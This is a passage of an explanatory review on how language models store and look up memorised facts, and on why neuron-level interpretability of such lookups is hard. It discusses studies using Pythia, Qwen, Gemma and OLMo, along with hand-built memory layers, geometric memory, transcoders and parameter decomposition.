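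The reduced model also fails for 14% of the two-token athletes whose sports the full model knows, so even a perfect explanation of its neurons would not cover every fact. Layers 7 to 15 account for some of the missing accuracy, and the team believes they mainly strengthen answers that the earlier layers have found.

To avoid some of these problems, the team also trained small networks with one or two feed-forward layers to memorise random yes/no labels for pairs of integers. They knew every fact these networks had to store and could generate as many as they wanted. The networks were no easier to read than Pythia. Nanda and colleagues did not publish the details, so other researchers cannot judge how thorough the search was. Lawrence Chan, a researcher who corresponded with them, reported that they had left the experiments out because the results were uniformly negative.

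### Tests in other models

Later research supports the claim about where the lookup happens. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used the same athletes with three larger models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. In each model, they looked for the layers where a probe's accuracy at predicting the sport rose quickly. They then changed the sport the model associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes by fine-tuning only the feed-forward layers in that range, and compared the result with edits to other parts of the model.

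The edits to the lookup layers carried over best to multiple-choice questions, a format the fine-tuning had not used. They were also harder to undo. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes, then tested them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the old answers after edits to components found by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes could also still decode the old sport almost without error from the early layers of models edited with causal tracing.

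The choice of layers mattered much less when Guo and colleagues changed every player of one sport to golf. A model can make that change after the lookup by treating one sport as another, without changing each athlete's sport separately. None of these experiments required an explanation of individual neurons. They show that the layers where the sport becomes readable are a good place to change it, but almost any mechanism inside those layers would be compatible with that result.

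In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to the idea that the neurons are unreadable. They looked for "entity cells", single neurons that respond to one person, place or thing whatever the prompt says about it. They put 200 well-known names into prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each name, they picked the neuron whose activation at the last token was both unusually high and steady across prompts.

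In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. The method selected a neuron in layer 2 for Barack Obama. Multiplying its activation by −3 reduced a score for the model's knowledge of Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump barely changed. By similar criteria, 131 of the 200 neurons had an effect specific to their own entity.

Yona and colleagues also tried to make the model recall facts about an entity without seeing its name. They replaced the name in a question with "X", set the vector at X to an average over many entities, and activated the chosen neuron. They tested this on 109 questions the model could answer when it saw the name. A correct answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated a different entity's neuron. The method also picked the same neuron for most misspellings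 of "Barack Obama" and for "Paris" in several languages.

These interventions are much stronger than anything the model does by itself. Multiplying an activation by −3 removes the neuron's contribution and then subtracts three times that amount. To activate a neuron, Yona and colleagues moved its activation away from its average by up to 200 times the normal amount, choosing whichever strength worked best for each entity. The results show that the neuron writes in a direction that later layers treat as the entity, but they are weaker evidence that the model depends on that one neuron in normal use.

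Some of the neurons may also detect a token instead of an entity. The method chose the same neuron for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another for both Japan and the Empire of Japan. All four names passed the test for a specific effect, but the two names in each pair end in the same word. Many other names, such as Paris and Texas, are single words, so the model may not need to combine tokens to recognise them. But 26 of the 48 people on the list also passed the test, including Michael Jackson and Will Smith, whose first names and surnames are both common.

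These findings are hard to reconcile with those from Pythia, where different neurons mattered for different facts about Michael Jordan. The models may differ. Yona and colleagues found candidate neurons in the early layers of all seven models they tested, which came from five families, but the effects were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B and much less consistent outside the Qwen family. Fame may also matter, since the method worked better for popular entities. The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B have about 19,000 neurons each, or 114,000 in total, which is enough for each of the most famous names to have its own neuron. A model that knows more names than that must store the rest another way.

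## Why might a lookup have no human-readable explanation?

Nanda and colleagues could not explain how five layers of Pythia turn an athlete's name into a sport. In the fourth *Fact Finding* post, Google DeepMind argues that this is not so surprising, because a network can solve some tasks only by memorising a table of answers, and it may then contain nothing for a person to interpret except that table.

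### Microfeatures and macrofeatures

The argument is about pure memorisation, in which examples already seen don't help predict new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's team.

Google DeepMind illustrates this with two sets of coloured points. In one set, every point is randomly blue or red, so a learner has to memorise them one by one. In the other, the points form a checkerboard of nine clusters, each a single colour. A learner can identify a point's cluster and answer with that cluster's colour, even for points it has never seen.

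A macrofeature is a general property that many examples share and that could support a rule, such as belonging to a particular cluster. A microfeature picks out one example or a few closely related ones, such as "is Michael Jordan". Some macrofeatures, such as "first name is George", apply to many athletes but reveal little about which sports they play. For the randomly coloured points, the only useful macrofeature is the colour itself, which the learner has to predict.

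The terms come from an analogy with physics. A microstate of a gas gives the position and velocity of every molecule, while a macrostate gives only quantities such as pressure and temperature. Memorisation resembles a question about the gas that requires knowing where the individual molecules are.

### The argument from pure memorisation

The argument has five steps:

1. In a pure memorisation task, no macrofeature of the input helps to determine the answer. If one did, it would also help with new examples, and the task would not be pure memorisation.
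2. On any finite list of inputs, a neuron's activation is exactly a weighted sum of microfeatures. The weight of each microfeature is the neuron's activation on that input.
3. Such a sum has a simpler description only if it matches a macrofeature. The task offers no useful macrofeatures, and the network has no need to represent useless ones.
4. A circuit explanation breaks a computation into simple steps whose inputs and outputs each mean something. Pure memorisation has no such steps between the question and the answer.
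5. The only complete explanation is therefore the table of questions and answers.

Google DeepMind gives the example of a neuron that computes

3 × is_LeBron_James + 1 × is_Aaron_Judge + … .

Each microfeature is 1 for its own athlete and 0 for everyone else, so the neuron returns 3 for James, a basketball player, and 1 for Judge, a baseball player. The formula is exact but only lists the neuron's activations. Each neuron is a small lookup table, and the layer adds these tables together.

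Suppose three neurons add 3, −1 and 0.5 to basketball's lead over baseball when the input is James, and 1, −2 and −0.5 when it is Judge. The totals are 2.5 and −1.5, so the layer favours the right sport for both men, even though the first neuron favours basketball for both. Training only has to make the totals come out right, so no single neuron needs to have a sensible pattern.

We can describe a network that has learned a general rule in the same way. For a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, we can describe each neuron with a table of 70,000 entries, one for each image. But if the high entries all belong to images with a vertical edge on the left, "detects a vertical edge on the left" is a much better description than the table. According to Google DeepMind, no such better description exists for pure memorisation.

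### A random table has no short description

A related argument is that the explanation may be too long for a person to understand. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. They suggest that people understand a system only when they can describe it compactly. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, although the game has 255,168 sequences of moves, but nobody knows a comparably short description of good play at Go. Much of what people know about the world is also a collection of peculiarities, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them.

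A counting argument shows that random facts rarely have a description much shorter than the full table of answers. A table of N facts, each with M equally likely answers, takes N log₂M bits. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) descriptions of at most L bits, and each describes at most one table. The share of tables that we can describe with at least c bits fewer than N log₂M is therefore less than 2^(1−c). A table that assigns one of three sports to each of 1,500 athletes takes about 2,400 bits, and fewer than one in a thousand such random tables has a description even 11 bits shorter. For nearly all random tables, no analysis of the network can find a short rule that generates the answers, because no such rule exists.

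The counting argument sets a minimum length for a complete explanation, but a long explanation can still be readable. A telephone directory, for example, can't be compressed much, but anyone can look up a number in it.

It also applies only to the facts. The hand-built layer with 20,000 facts has 12 million weights, but anyone with the key and value vectors can reproduce every weight from the list of facts, the starting number for a random-number generator and a few lines of code. The list takes about 286,000 bits, far fewer than the weights take. Lillicrap and Kording likewise recommend studying learning rules and architectures, which remain short and understandable even when the trained weights are not.

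### Different weights, same facts

The hand-built layers suggest another reason why a neuron's mixture of names may mean nothing. Nichani and colleagues and Garcia and colleagues draw a layer's input weights at random, then calculate the output weights from the list of facts. If we draw new input weights and repeat the calculation, the new layer will almost certainly store the same facts, as long as it is comfortably large enough. But every neuron will respond differently to every name. A neuron that returned −1.2 for Michael Jordan might now return 0.4. There is therefore no explanation beyond the random draw for why the original neuron responded more strongly to James than to Judge.

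This inference is weaker for layers that store facts more densely. Garcia and colleagues' most efficient version fits its input weights to the facts, and a layer that stores many facts with shared answers has to keep some of the information in its input weights. We therefore can't freely replace those weights with new random ones. Some choices can still be arbitrary. In the encoder–decoder design, choosing new random gate directions changes the other weights but not the stored facts.

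Trained networks also reach different solutions to the same memorisation task. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 image networks from different random starts on one set of randomly labelled pictures. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training pictures. As training went on, they became more confident about new pictures but disagreed more with one another. Across the different starts, a new picture was equally likely to be given any of the ten labels. By contrast, networks trained on the true labels largely agreed even on new pictures. We would expect the networks trained on random labels to disagree if those labels leave nothing general to learn. The experiment compared the networks' answers and did not examine their neurons.

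The same experiments show that networks do not memorise each example in isolation. According to the curve that Attri and Guth fitted, a network needed about 59 passes through 3,125 randomly labelled pictures to get 95% of them right, but only about 36 passes through 50,000. The curve is equivalent to about 35 presentations of each picture, plus roughly 75,000 more in total, however many pictures there are. This fixed total was nearly the same for true labels and for random images. Attri and Guth leave the cause open, but one possibility is that the network needs these extra presentations to get training started. The examples would then share a start-up phase, which would not imply that they share any readable structure.

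Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neuron activations on 100 million tokens across five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had a counterpart in the other models that consistently responded to the same inputs. Those neurons usually had a clear interpretation. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) finds that the share rises during training to nearly 6%, and that these neurons matter more to the models' predictions than all the others.

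The remaining neurons could be storing facts in arbitrary mixtures, or they could represent meaningful features that each model spreads over its neurons differently. A lack of matching neurons is therefore consistent with the argument but doesn't establish it.

### Where the argument is weaker

Pure memorisation has no useful macrofeatures by definition, but we need evidence to tell whether a particular lookup in a language model is pure memorisation.

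The definition also needs an exception for the answer itself. "Plays basketball" is a general property that many athletes share, and it determines which sport they play. Google DeepMind excludes it because the network doesn't have this information until it has done the lookup. That is reasonable for a lookup in a single step, but Pythia's lookup took several layers, and the sport became easier to read from one layer to the next. A later layer could use an earlier layer's tentative "probably plays basketball", which would be an intermediate state with an obvious meaning. The argument therefore applies best to the steps before any part of the answer has appeared.

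A network can avoid unreadable mixtures even when it has no useful macrofeatures. A layer with one neuron per name can solve a pure memorisation task, and each neuron then represents a single microfeature. The encoder for two-hot keys stores several items per neuron and is still readable. But without useful macrofeatures, we lose one reason to expect readable steps. An image network has to detect something like edges to recognise new pictures, whereas a network that memorises random facts gains nothing by grouping names in a way that makes sense to people.

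The shortage of neurons matters more here than the lack of macrofeatures. When a layer has fewer neurons than names, some neurons must respond to several names, and no grouping of names works better for the task than another.

The table is the only complete explanation of both the layer with one neuron per name and the hand-built layer with 20,000 facts. But the first layer is far easier to inspect, because each row of the table has its own place in it, and someone could read, check or delete that row separately. In the hand-built layer, every row involves every neuron.

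### Three things an explanation could cover

Whether a lookup has an explanation depends on what we want to explain, which could be the general scheme, the role of one neuron, or why a particular name leads to a particular answer. The table compares three kinds of layer.

| | One neuron per name | Hand-built layer with 20,000 facts | Layer in a large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General scheme | Each neuron detects a name and adds its answer | Neurons take random measurements of the key, and the output weights add up the stored values | Unknown, and several schemes fit the evidence |
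| Role of one neuron | Recognises one name | Takes one random measurement and helps to store every fact | Clear for some neurons, unknown for most |
| Why this name gives this answer | Its neuron was active | Its own fact adds about 1 to the margin, and the other facts mostly cancel out | Researchers can narrow it down to certain layers |

We fully understand the hand-built layer as an algorithm, including why it works, when it fails and roughly how many facts it can hold. We can also explain any single answer exactly by listing how much each of the 20,000 stored facts contributed to the margin. But there is nothing to know about a single neuron beyond its random measurement and the list of facts.

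Pythia is harder to explain because the general scheme is unknown too. The argument from pure memorisation doesn't rule out finding it. A scheme such as "hash the name, then look it up" could describe how the computation is organised even if no single neuron had a meaning. Garcia and colleagues prove that any feed-forward layer is equivalent to a Hebbian memory, which gives such layers a common form but doesn't show how training arrived at the weights.

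Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a useful description exists at an intermediate level, comparable to the temperature and pressure of a gas. They argue that gas molecules are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of a lifetime of experience. The comparison with a gas holds fairly well for the hand-built layer, though, because its neurons are statistically interchangeable. We can predict how often the layer will be wrong from the formula for cross-talk, √(2N/(md)), which uses only the number of facts, neurons and dimensions. But like the temperature of a gas, the formula describes only the whole, so we can't use it to find a particular fact, such as which sport Michael Jordan plays.

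### Memorisation with rules of thumb

Most real facts are not completely arbitrary. Google DeepMind describes an intermediate case, memorisation with rules of thumb, in which earlier examples help somewhat with new ones but perfect accuracy still requires memorisation. For English plurals, for example, adding "s" is usually right, but a model has to memorise exceptions such as "children".

A rule like this can save a lot of storage. Suppose 200 of 10,000 nouns are irregular. Recording which ones they are takes about 1,400 bits, or 7 bits per exception, and the model also has to store the irregular forms. It doesn't have to store anything for the other 9,800 nouns.

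One fact can also help predict another. In another of Google DeepMind's examples, each point has a colour and a shape, and blue points are nearly always circles while red points are nearly always crosses. If colour and shape are each evenly split and follow this pattern 90% of the time, storing both takes about 1.5 bits per point instead of 2. The rule "blue means circle" is a macrofeature that a researcher could hope to find in the network, but each point's colour is still arbitrary.

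Real data contains many such regularities. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small models on a table of real companies and tested them on companies they had not seen. For most attributes, the models got some answers exactly right. A company's name may contain the name of a region, which helps predict the company's longitude. The name can also indicate the kind of business, which helps predict registered capital, since an investment company usually has far more than a fruit shop. The attributes the models guessed best for new companies were also the easiest to memorise.

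The models stored related attributes of the same company, such as its type and its type code, more efficiently than unrelated ones. But learning a fact in one direction didn't help them store it in the other. A model that had to name a company's legal representative from the company, and the company from the representative, did no better than if the two tasks had involved different companies.

That failure may partly reflect how the models were trained. Basareh and colleagues' models needed less capacity for symmetric relations than for random facts, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size. A network therefore does not necessarily learn a regularity that is present in its data.

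Guessing also complicates the evidence about where recall happens. Given "Astrid Lindgren was born in", a model may answer "Sweden" because it knows about the author or because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined 1,209 facts that earlier studies had treated as known to GPT-2 XL. They judged that 510 of the correct answers probably relied on shortcuts such as the form of a name or words shared between question and answer. They also found that 365 of the facts were about subjects so obscure that the model probably hadn't memorised them.

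They then built separate test sets for exact recall and shortcuts. The shortcut set used invented people, because a model can't have memorised anything about them. Causal tracing again pointed to the middle feed-forward layers at the subject for exact recall, but to late feed-forward layers at the end of the prompt for shortcuts. An explanation of one process may therefore not apply to the other, even when the answers look the same.

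### How much of a mixed lookup is readable?

Some experiments suggest that the rule can stay readable after a network has memorised exceptions to it. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 addition problems, 5% of which had wrong answers. Early in training, the model gave the correct sum even for those problems. Later it learned to reproduce the wrong answers, while still adding new numbers correctly.

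Du and colleagues then used the model's own output vectors to read its internal state after each layer. After the second-to-last layer, this reading gave the first digit of the correct sum for about 50% of the memorised problems and the first digit of the memorised answer for about 10%. After the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. The model was still working out the correct sum, then replacing it with the memorised answer in the last layer.

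The exceptions were small changes to neurons already used for addition. One neuron responded to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, a pattern that is easy to describe. The model had memorised 6,108 as the answer to 3,536 + 4,028, which is actually 7,564. The neuron's activation fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, but only for this problem. When Du and colleagues restored the neurons' earlier activations, the memorised answers largely disappeared, while new addition problems were hardly affected.

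A short description of that neuron would be correct for most inputs and wrong for the memorised ones. A complete description would also need a list of exceptions, and nothing about the numbers 3,536 and 4,028 explains why they are on the list. These were small models with few exceptions, and most facts about people are not exceptions to a rule as strong as addition.

For athletes, the rules are much weaker. A probe given only the tokens of a name guessed the sport about 50% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. If that is the best possible guess from the name, at least 1 of the 1.6 bits needed to pick one of three sports is arbitrary. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* makes a similar point about the founding years of institutions. Common sense may narrow the year to a range of about 500 years, but picking the right one still takes about 9 bits.

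If better training methods could turn such facts into rules, newer models should know more facts than older ones of the same size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested this on 100 open models and found no significant improvement over time. It deliberately excluded facts that a model could work out, so the result applies only to the arbitrary facts that remain.

*The Cost of Compression* (2026) uses a simple model of structure in which each independent fact determines the answers to several questions. A person's year of birth, for example, also determines the decade and the century. A network that has learned these connections has fewer facts to store, but it still has to store the year, and the connections also take up capacity. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) points out that the information a network holds about random facts can't exceed its total capacity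 minus what it uses for general structure. Lu and colleagues observed this tradeoff in models trained on company facts, which stored fewer of those facts when the training also included a language task.

### Voting neurons and influential examples

Google DeepMind suggests two other kinds of explanation that don't require each neuron to have a meaning. One compares the network to bagging, a method of training many weak classifiers and combining their votes. Each neuron would be only slightly better than chance at favouring the right answer, but the neurons' errors would be unrelated, so they would largely cancel out.

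The hand-built layer works much like this. A single neuron favours the right answer over a given wrong one about 54% of the time. If 4,000 such neurons each had one equal vote and their errors were independent, the majority would almost always be right. But if each pair of votes had a correlation of 0.01, the majority would be right only about 79% of the time. Researchers could therefore test this account by measuring how correlated the neurons' errors are, without interpreting any neuron.

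Pythia doesn't fit the simplest version of this account, in which neurons are weak classifiers that vote independently. Its layers depend on one another, and its baseball neuron is much better than a weak classifier. Researchers could still propose a version with a few strong voters, or one in which later neurons correct earlier ones. Google DeepMind's researchers see this as the main difficulty, because every rejected hypothesis has many variants that are harder to test. They also question how useful such an account would be without meaningful intermediate steps.

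The other approach is to ask which training examples led the network to an answer, rather than how it computes the answer. Influence functions estimate how an output would change if a particular example had been given more or less weight in training. For a network trained directly on a list of facts, the result would be trivial, since the answer to each question is on the list. A language model learns facts from ordinary text, where the source of an answer is less obvious. If the model answers "Sweden" to a question about Astrid Lindgren, tracing the answer to articles about her would suggest that it had memorised the fact, while tracing it to articles about other people with Swedish names would suggest that it had guessed from her name.

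## Is there evidence that lookups can be readable after all?

Some trained networks arrange arbitrary facts in an order a person could follow, although the premise of the argument from pure memorisation is that a network gains nothing by doing so. The clearest example is a small transformer that learns its own vectors for people and things, unlike the hand-built layers, which used fixed random vectors.

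### Storing the answers in the subject's own vector

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* uses a task in which each of N subjects has one answer for each of R relations. For each relation, the answers are a random reordering of the same N items. The model receives a subject token and a relation token and must output the answer.

The theoretical construction gives each possible answer a code of 6 log₂N numbers, each +1 or −1. A subject's embedding consists of the codes of its answers, one per relation, followed by a zero. A relation's embedding is zero except in the last place, which holds the relation's number.

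Suppose that relation 1 is "plays the sport of" and relation 2 is "was born in". To keep the example short, let the codes have only three numbers, with (1, −1, 1) for basketball and (−1, −1, 1) for New York. The embeddings are then

Michael Jordan: (1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 0)

was born in: (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2).

Attention adds them, which gives (1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 2). The feed-forward network has to keep the second block and erase the first. For block ℓ and relation number j, it computes a penalty of 2|j − ℓ| and replaces each entry v of the block with

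ReLU(v − penalty) − ReLU(−v − penalty).

With a penalty of 0, this returns v (for v = −1, it gives 0 − 1 = −1). With a penalty of 2 or more, both ReLUs receive negative inputs, so the result is 0. The sport block has a penalty of 2 and becomes all zeros, while the birthplace block has a penalty of 0 and is unchanged. Adding the blocks gives (−1, −1, 1), the code for New York.

We can describe what every neuron in this network does, and the same feed-forward weights work for any set of facts. For N subjects and R relations, the embedding needs 6R log₂N + 1 dimensions, which is 1,153 for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. Doubling the number of subjects adds only 96 dimensions.

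### Does training find the same solution?

The researchers trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, for a total of up to 65,536 facts. With learned embeddings, a width of 128 was enough to recall every fact. When they froze the subject embeddings at their random starting values, the model needed a width of 512.

They also varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768, with 8 relations, and searched for the smallest width that gave 95% accuracy. With learned embeddings, this width grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects. With frozen embeddings, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects when the layer always had 64 neurons, and roughly in proportion to the square root of that number when the number of neurons grew with the width. Both frozen results fit a layer whose capacity is proportional to the number of neurons times the width,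 as in the hand-built layers.

A width of 128 is far below the construction's 1,153 dimensions, so a trained model cannot give each answer its own block of that size, and the answers have to overlap. Three tests indicate that the model still keeps them separable.

The first is a linear readout. For each relation, the researchers fitted a linear map from a subject's embedding to the vector of its answer, then tested the map on subjects they had left out of the fitting. The map was almost always right when the model was wide enough to store the facts, but it did no better than chance on frozen random embeddings.

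In the second test, the researchers used the readout map to calculate the smallest change to a subject's vector that would replace its answer for one relation. After this change, the model usually gave the new answer for that relation and kept its old answers for the others. The results were best when they used only the strongest directions of each map and chose how many to keep separately for each model, which somewhat inflates the scores.

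In the third and most revealing test, the researchers froze the trained model, invented a new set of random facts, and used the readout maps to calculate a new vector for each subject. Without further training, the frozen layer answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts. A layer that had stored the original facts in its weights could not have done this, and models trained on frozen embeddings scored near chance.

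The errors of models that are too small also fit this explanation. At a width of 48, a model with 16 relations got 59% of the facts right. Of its errors, 84% were correct answers to a different question about the same person, such as the birthplace instead of the sport. Random guessing would produce such an error 0.37% of the time. In a model with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy, 39% of errors were of this kind.

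### Where the facts went

The feed-forward layer is readable in this model because it doesn't have to store the facts. The model has about as many parameters in total as other designs, as *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* acknowledges, but most of the storage is in the embedding table. At a width of 128, the model stores 128 facts per feed-forward neuron, but the neurons hold few or none of them. The table of subject vectors has 524,288 numbers, while the feed-forward layer has 512 neurons and 131,072 weights.

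Moving the facts still makes them easier to read. The table has one row per subject, and a single map for each relation extracts the answer from every row. The encoder for two-hot keys already showed that dense storage can be readable, but here training produced a readable arrangement on its own.

A language model, however, has no row for Michael Jordan, so its early layers have to build his vector from their own weights. The geometric account explains how a small layer could pick out his sport from that vector, but not how the earlier neurons produce the vector for a name of several tokens. Nanda and colleagues could not work that out in Pythia either.

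An experiment with ordinary sentences shows how much the way text is split into tokens affects the readability of lookups. A one-layer model with about 7.3 million parameters was trained on 184,000 sentences about real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, and memorised over 99% of them. When each word was a separate token, linear readouts from the embeddings were right for 71% of the subjects not used to fit them. In a similar experiment where every name was a single token, the figure was over 97%.

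Chained questions are another limit. To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" in one pass, the model needs either a block in x's vector for every chain of two relations or a feed-forward layer about as wide as the number of facts, which is an ordinary lookup table. With 16 relations, the first option takes 256 blocks instead of 16. If the model first writes the wife's name, the small selector is enough, because the model can then fetch the wife's vector.

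### Readouts from pretrained models

The same researchers looked for this structure in five pretrained models with 0.5 billion to about 14 billion parameters. For each relation, they trained a linear map from the model's internal vector for a name to the output vector of the answer's first token. They measured success by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. In the best layer, the average score was 0.69 for people and 0.44 for films.

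Much of this score requires no lookup, since some answers are easy to guess from the name alone. For people, the map reached 0.44 on the token embeddings, before any layer had processed the name. The later layers raised the score to 0.69.

A second test used facts from Wikipedia that each model demonstrably knew. Across three models, the maps ranked the right answer first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, they got 86% of the languages people speak right but only 35% of their birthplaces. The readout worked worse for the more arbitrary fact, although birthplaces are also harder to fit because there are so many of them. The researchers did not change anything inside these models, so the results show that the information is present in a simple form but not that the models use it that way.

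### Arbitrary links that form a map

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues found that networks can create readable structure even when memorising does not require it. They trained models on the links of a large graph with many separate paths starting from one central point. Each link is arbitrary, so knowing the others does not help to predict it.

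They then gave the model the last point on a path and asked for the first point after the centre. An associative memory would have to follow the links back one at a time, for up to ten steps, and learning this without help on the intermediate steps should be extremely hard. Yet after practice on 75% of the paths, models answered correctly for unseen paths, in some cases with 100% accuracy, on graphs with up to 50,000 points.

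The model could do this because it had placed points on the same path close together. In an associative memory, the score for a pair of points u and v is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), where the vectors Φ are arbitrary and the matrix W holds the links. In what Noroozizadeh and colleagues call a geometric memory, the score is Φ(u)·Φ(v), and the vectors reflect the shape of the graph. Points can therefore be close even if no example linked them.

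The clusters appeared even when the model trained only on single links and never had to find a path. The networks therefore represented a general property, "lies on path 7", that didn't help with their task. This weakens one step in the argument from pure memorisation, namely that a network has no need to represent such properties.

Capacity, ease of learning and compactness do not explain why the networks learn the geometric solution. With frozen embeddings, the same small networks could store the links associatively, so they had enough room for an ordinary lookup. The associative solution was also easier to find, taking about 2 training steps on very small graphs compared with about 100 for the geometric one. For sparse graphs like these, it is at most twice as complex. In a simpler two-layer model, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the geometry to a tendency of gradient descent to favour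 the large-scale structure of the graph, but they do not know why deeper networks favour the geometric solution.

We don't know how far this applies to facts about people. The experiments used symbols instead of natural language, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues say that the associative view is enough for unconnected facts. Athletes are connected only through their sport, so at most we could expect basketball players to cluster together. Such clusters would make the answer readable, as it already is in Pythia, but would not explain how the model assigns each player to a cluster.

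### Features and the weights behind them

A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions and rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few of them. If we trained one on Pythia's residual stream after the lookup layers, it might find a direction for "plays basketball" that is active for Michael Jordan. That would describe the result of the lookup but not explain how the weights turned the name's two tokens into that direction, because the autoencoder learns only from the vectors.

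A transcoder, which predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input, comes closer. It uses many features, only a few of which are active at once. But it is a separate network from the layer, with its own weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, point out that a large enough transcoder could memorise the data by giving every training example its own feature. For a layer that stores facts, the result would be a readable table, with one feature for Michael Jordan and another for Tim Duncan. The table would show what the layer outputs for each name, but not how a layer with fewer neurons than names produces those outputs.

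Researchers use transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) used MEMIT to edit facts in Gemma-2-2B, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and compared the graphs before and after. Their transcoder had 426,000 features, each able to write to every later layer.

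The edit made the graphs less reliable on prompts about the edited fact. The replacement score measures how much of the route to the answer runs through features instead of unexplained error. Its median fell by about 0.3 on these prompts and hardly changed on prompts about related facts. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because the transcoder had learned to imitate the original layers, so the new fact shows up as error. Further training on the edited model did not restore the score.

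The features were often easy to interpret. Those that changed included features for the history and geography of the old and new answers. Single features rarely changed the answer, but groups did. In the unedited model, activating the top 5% of the features that had appeared raised the new answer's score by about 10 points, compared with 6 for the same number of features ranked highest for overall influence. For suppressing the old answer, the simpler ranking by overall influence worked about as well or better.

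In the Eiffel Tower example, the features that vanished were mostly at the end of the prompt, in layers 15 to 25. By then, the model has normally finished looking up the subject, so these features describe how it uses the answer. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) reports readable features much earlier in the same model, in layers 4 to 7. On questions that depend on the date, these layers had features for time in general and for particular years. But those features describe the question, and finding the one for 2022 doesn't show how the model stores the winner of that year's German basketball league.

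### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to explain a model's weights directly. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Training looks for a split in which only a few of these parts are needed for any given input. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, so in principle the method can separate computations in superposition. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced an earlier version on toy models, and Bushnaq and colleagues extended it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

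The main safeguard against invented explanations is an adversarial test. If a part is unnecessary for an input, removing it should not matter, whichever other unnecessary parts the model keeps. An optimiser therefore searches for the combination of supposedly unnecessary parts whose removal does the most damage.

For example, given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts that by themselves predicted "her" with a probability of 0.895. The explanation was easy to follow. One path carried the information that a princess is female, and the other that a pronoun often follows "lost". But under the adversarial test, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six parts were enough to produce the answer but did not account for what the rest of the model was doing.

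A version that took the test into account needed 150 parts, and its probability under attack was still only 0.443. One part on its main path responded to both female names and apparently unrelated scientific text. The decomposition as a whole held up reasonably well against about 20 steps of adversarial search but failed badly after 160.

Bushnaq and colleagues did not report a test on arbitrary facts. The hand-built layer with 20,000 facts suggests why such a test would be difficult. We know the correct decomposition of its output weights, which has one simple matrix for each fact, and a query needs only one of them. But an adversary could remove the facts whose cross-talk helps the right answer and keep those whose cross-talk hurts it, so that the cross-talk no longer cancels. The harmful terms add up to about 4.5 against a signal of 1, so the correct decomposition would fail a complete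 adversarial test. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a similar problem in a toy case and conclude that complete robustness is not always desirable, but they do not yet know how much robustness to require.

Their method also found 6,500 to 7,000 active parts however many they allowed, while transcoders kept adding features as they grew. This is good evidence that the method does not create ever narrower parts. However, the count includes only parts active at least once per million tokens. A part for one obscure fact would probably fall below that threshold, so we can learn little from the count about how the model stores rare facts.

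### Finding weights that few examples use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memorised material from general skills without interpreting any single part of the model. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the model's errors increase as its weights move in a given direction.

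Changing the weights slightly in certain directions can destroy a single memorised example, so the loss for that example curves sharply in those directions. But different examples depend on different directions, so when the loss is averaged over a lot of text, it is nearly flat in directions that only a few examples use and stays curved in directions that many share. Merullo and colleagues therefore split the weight matrices into simple parts, ranked them by average curvature, and removed the flattest ones from the input weights of three late feed-forward layers in OLMo-2 7B.

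| Task | Share of the original score after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93% to 99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3% to 16% |

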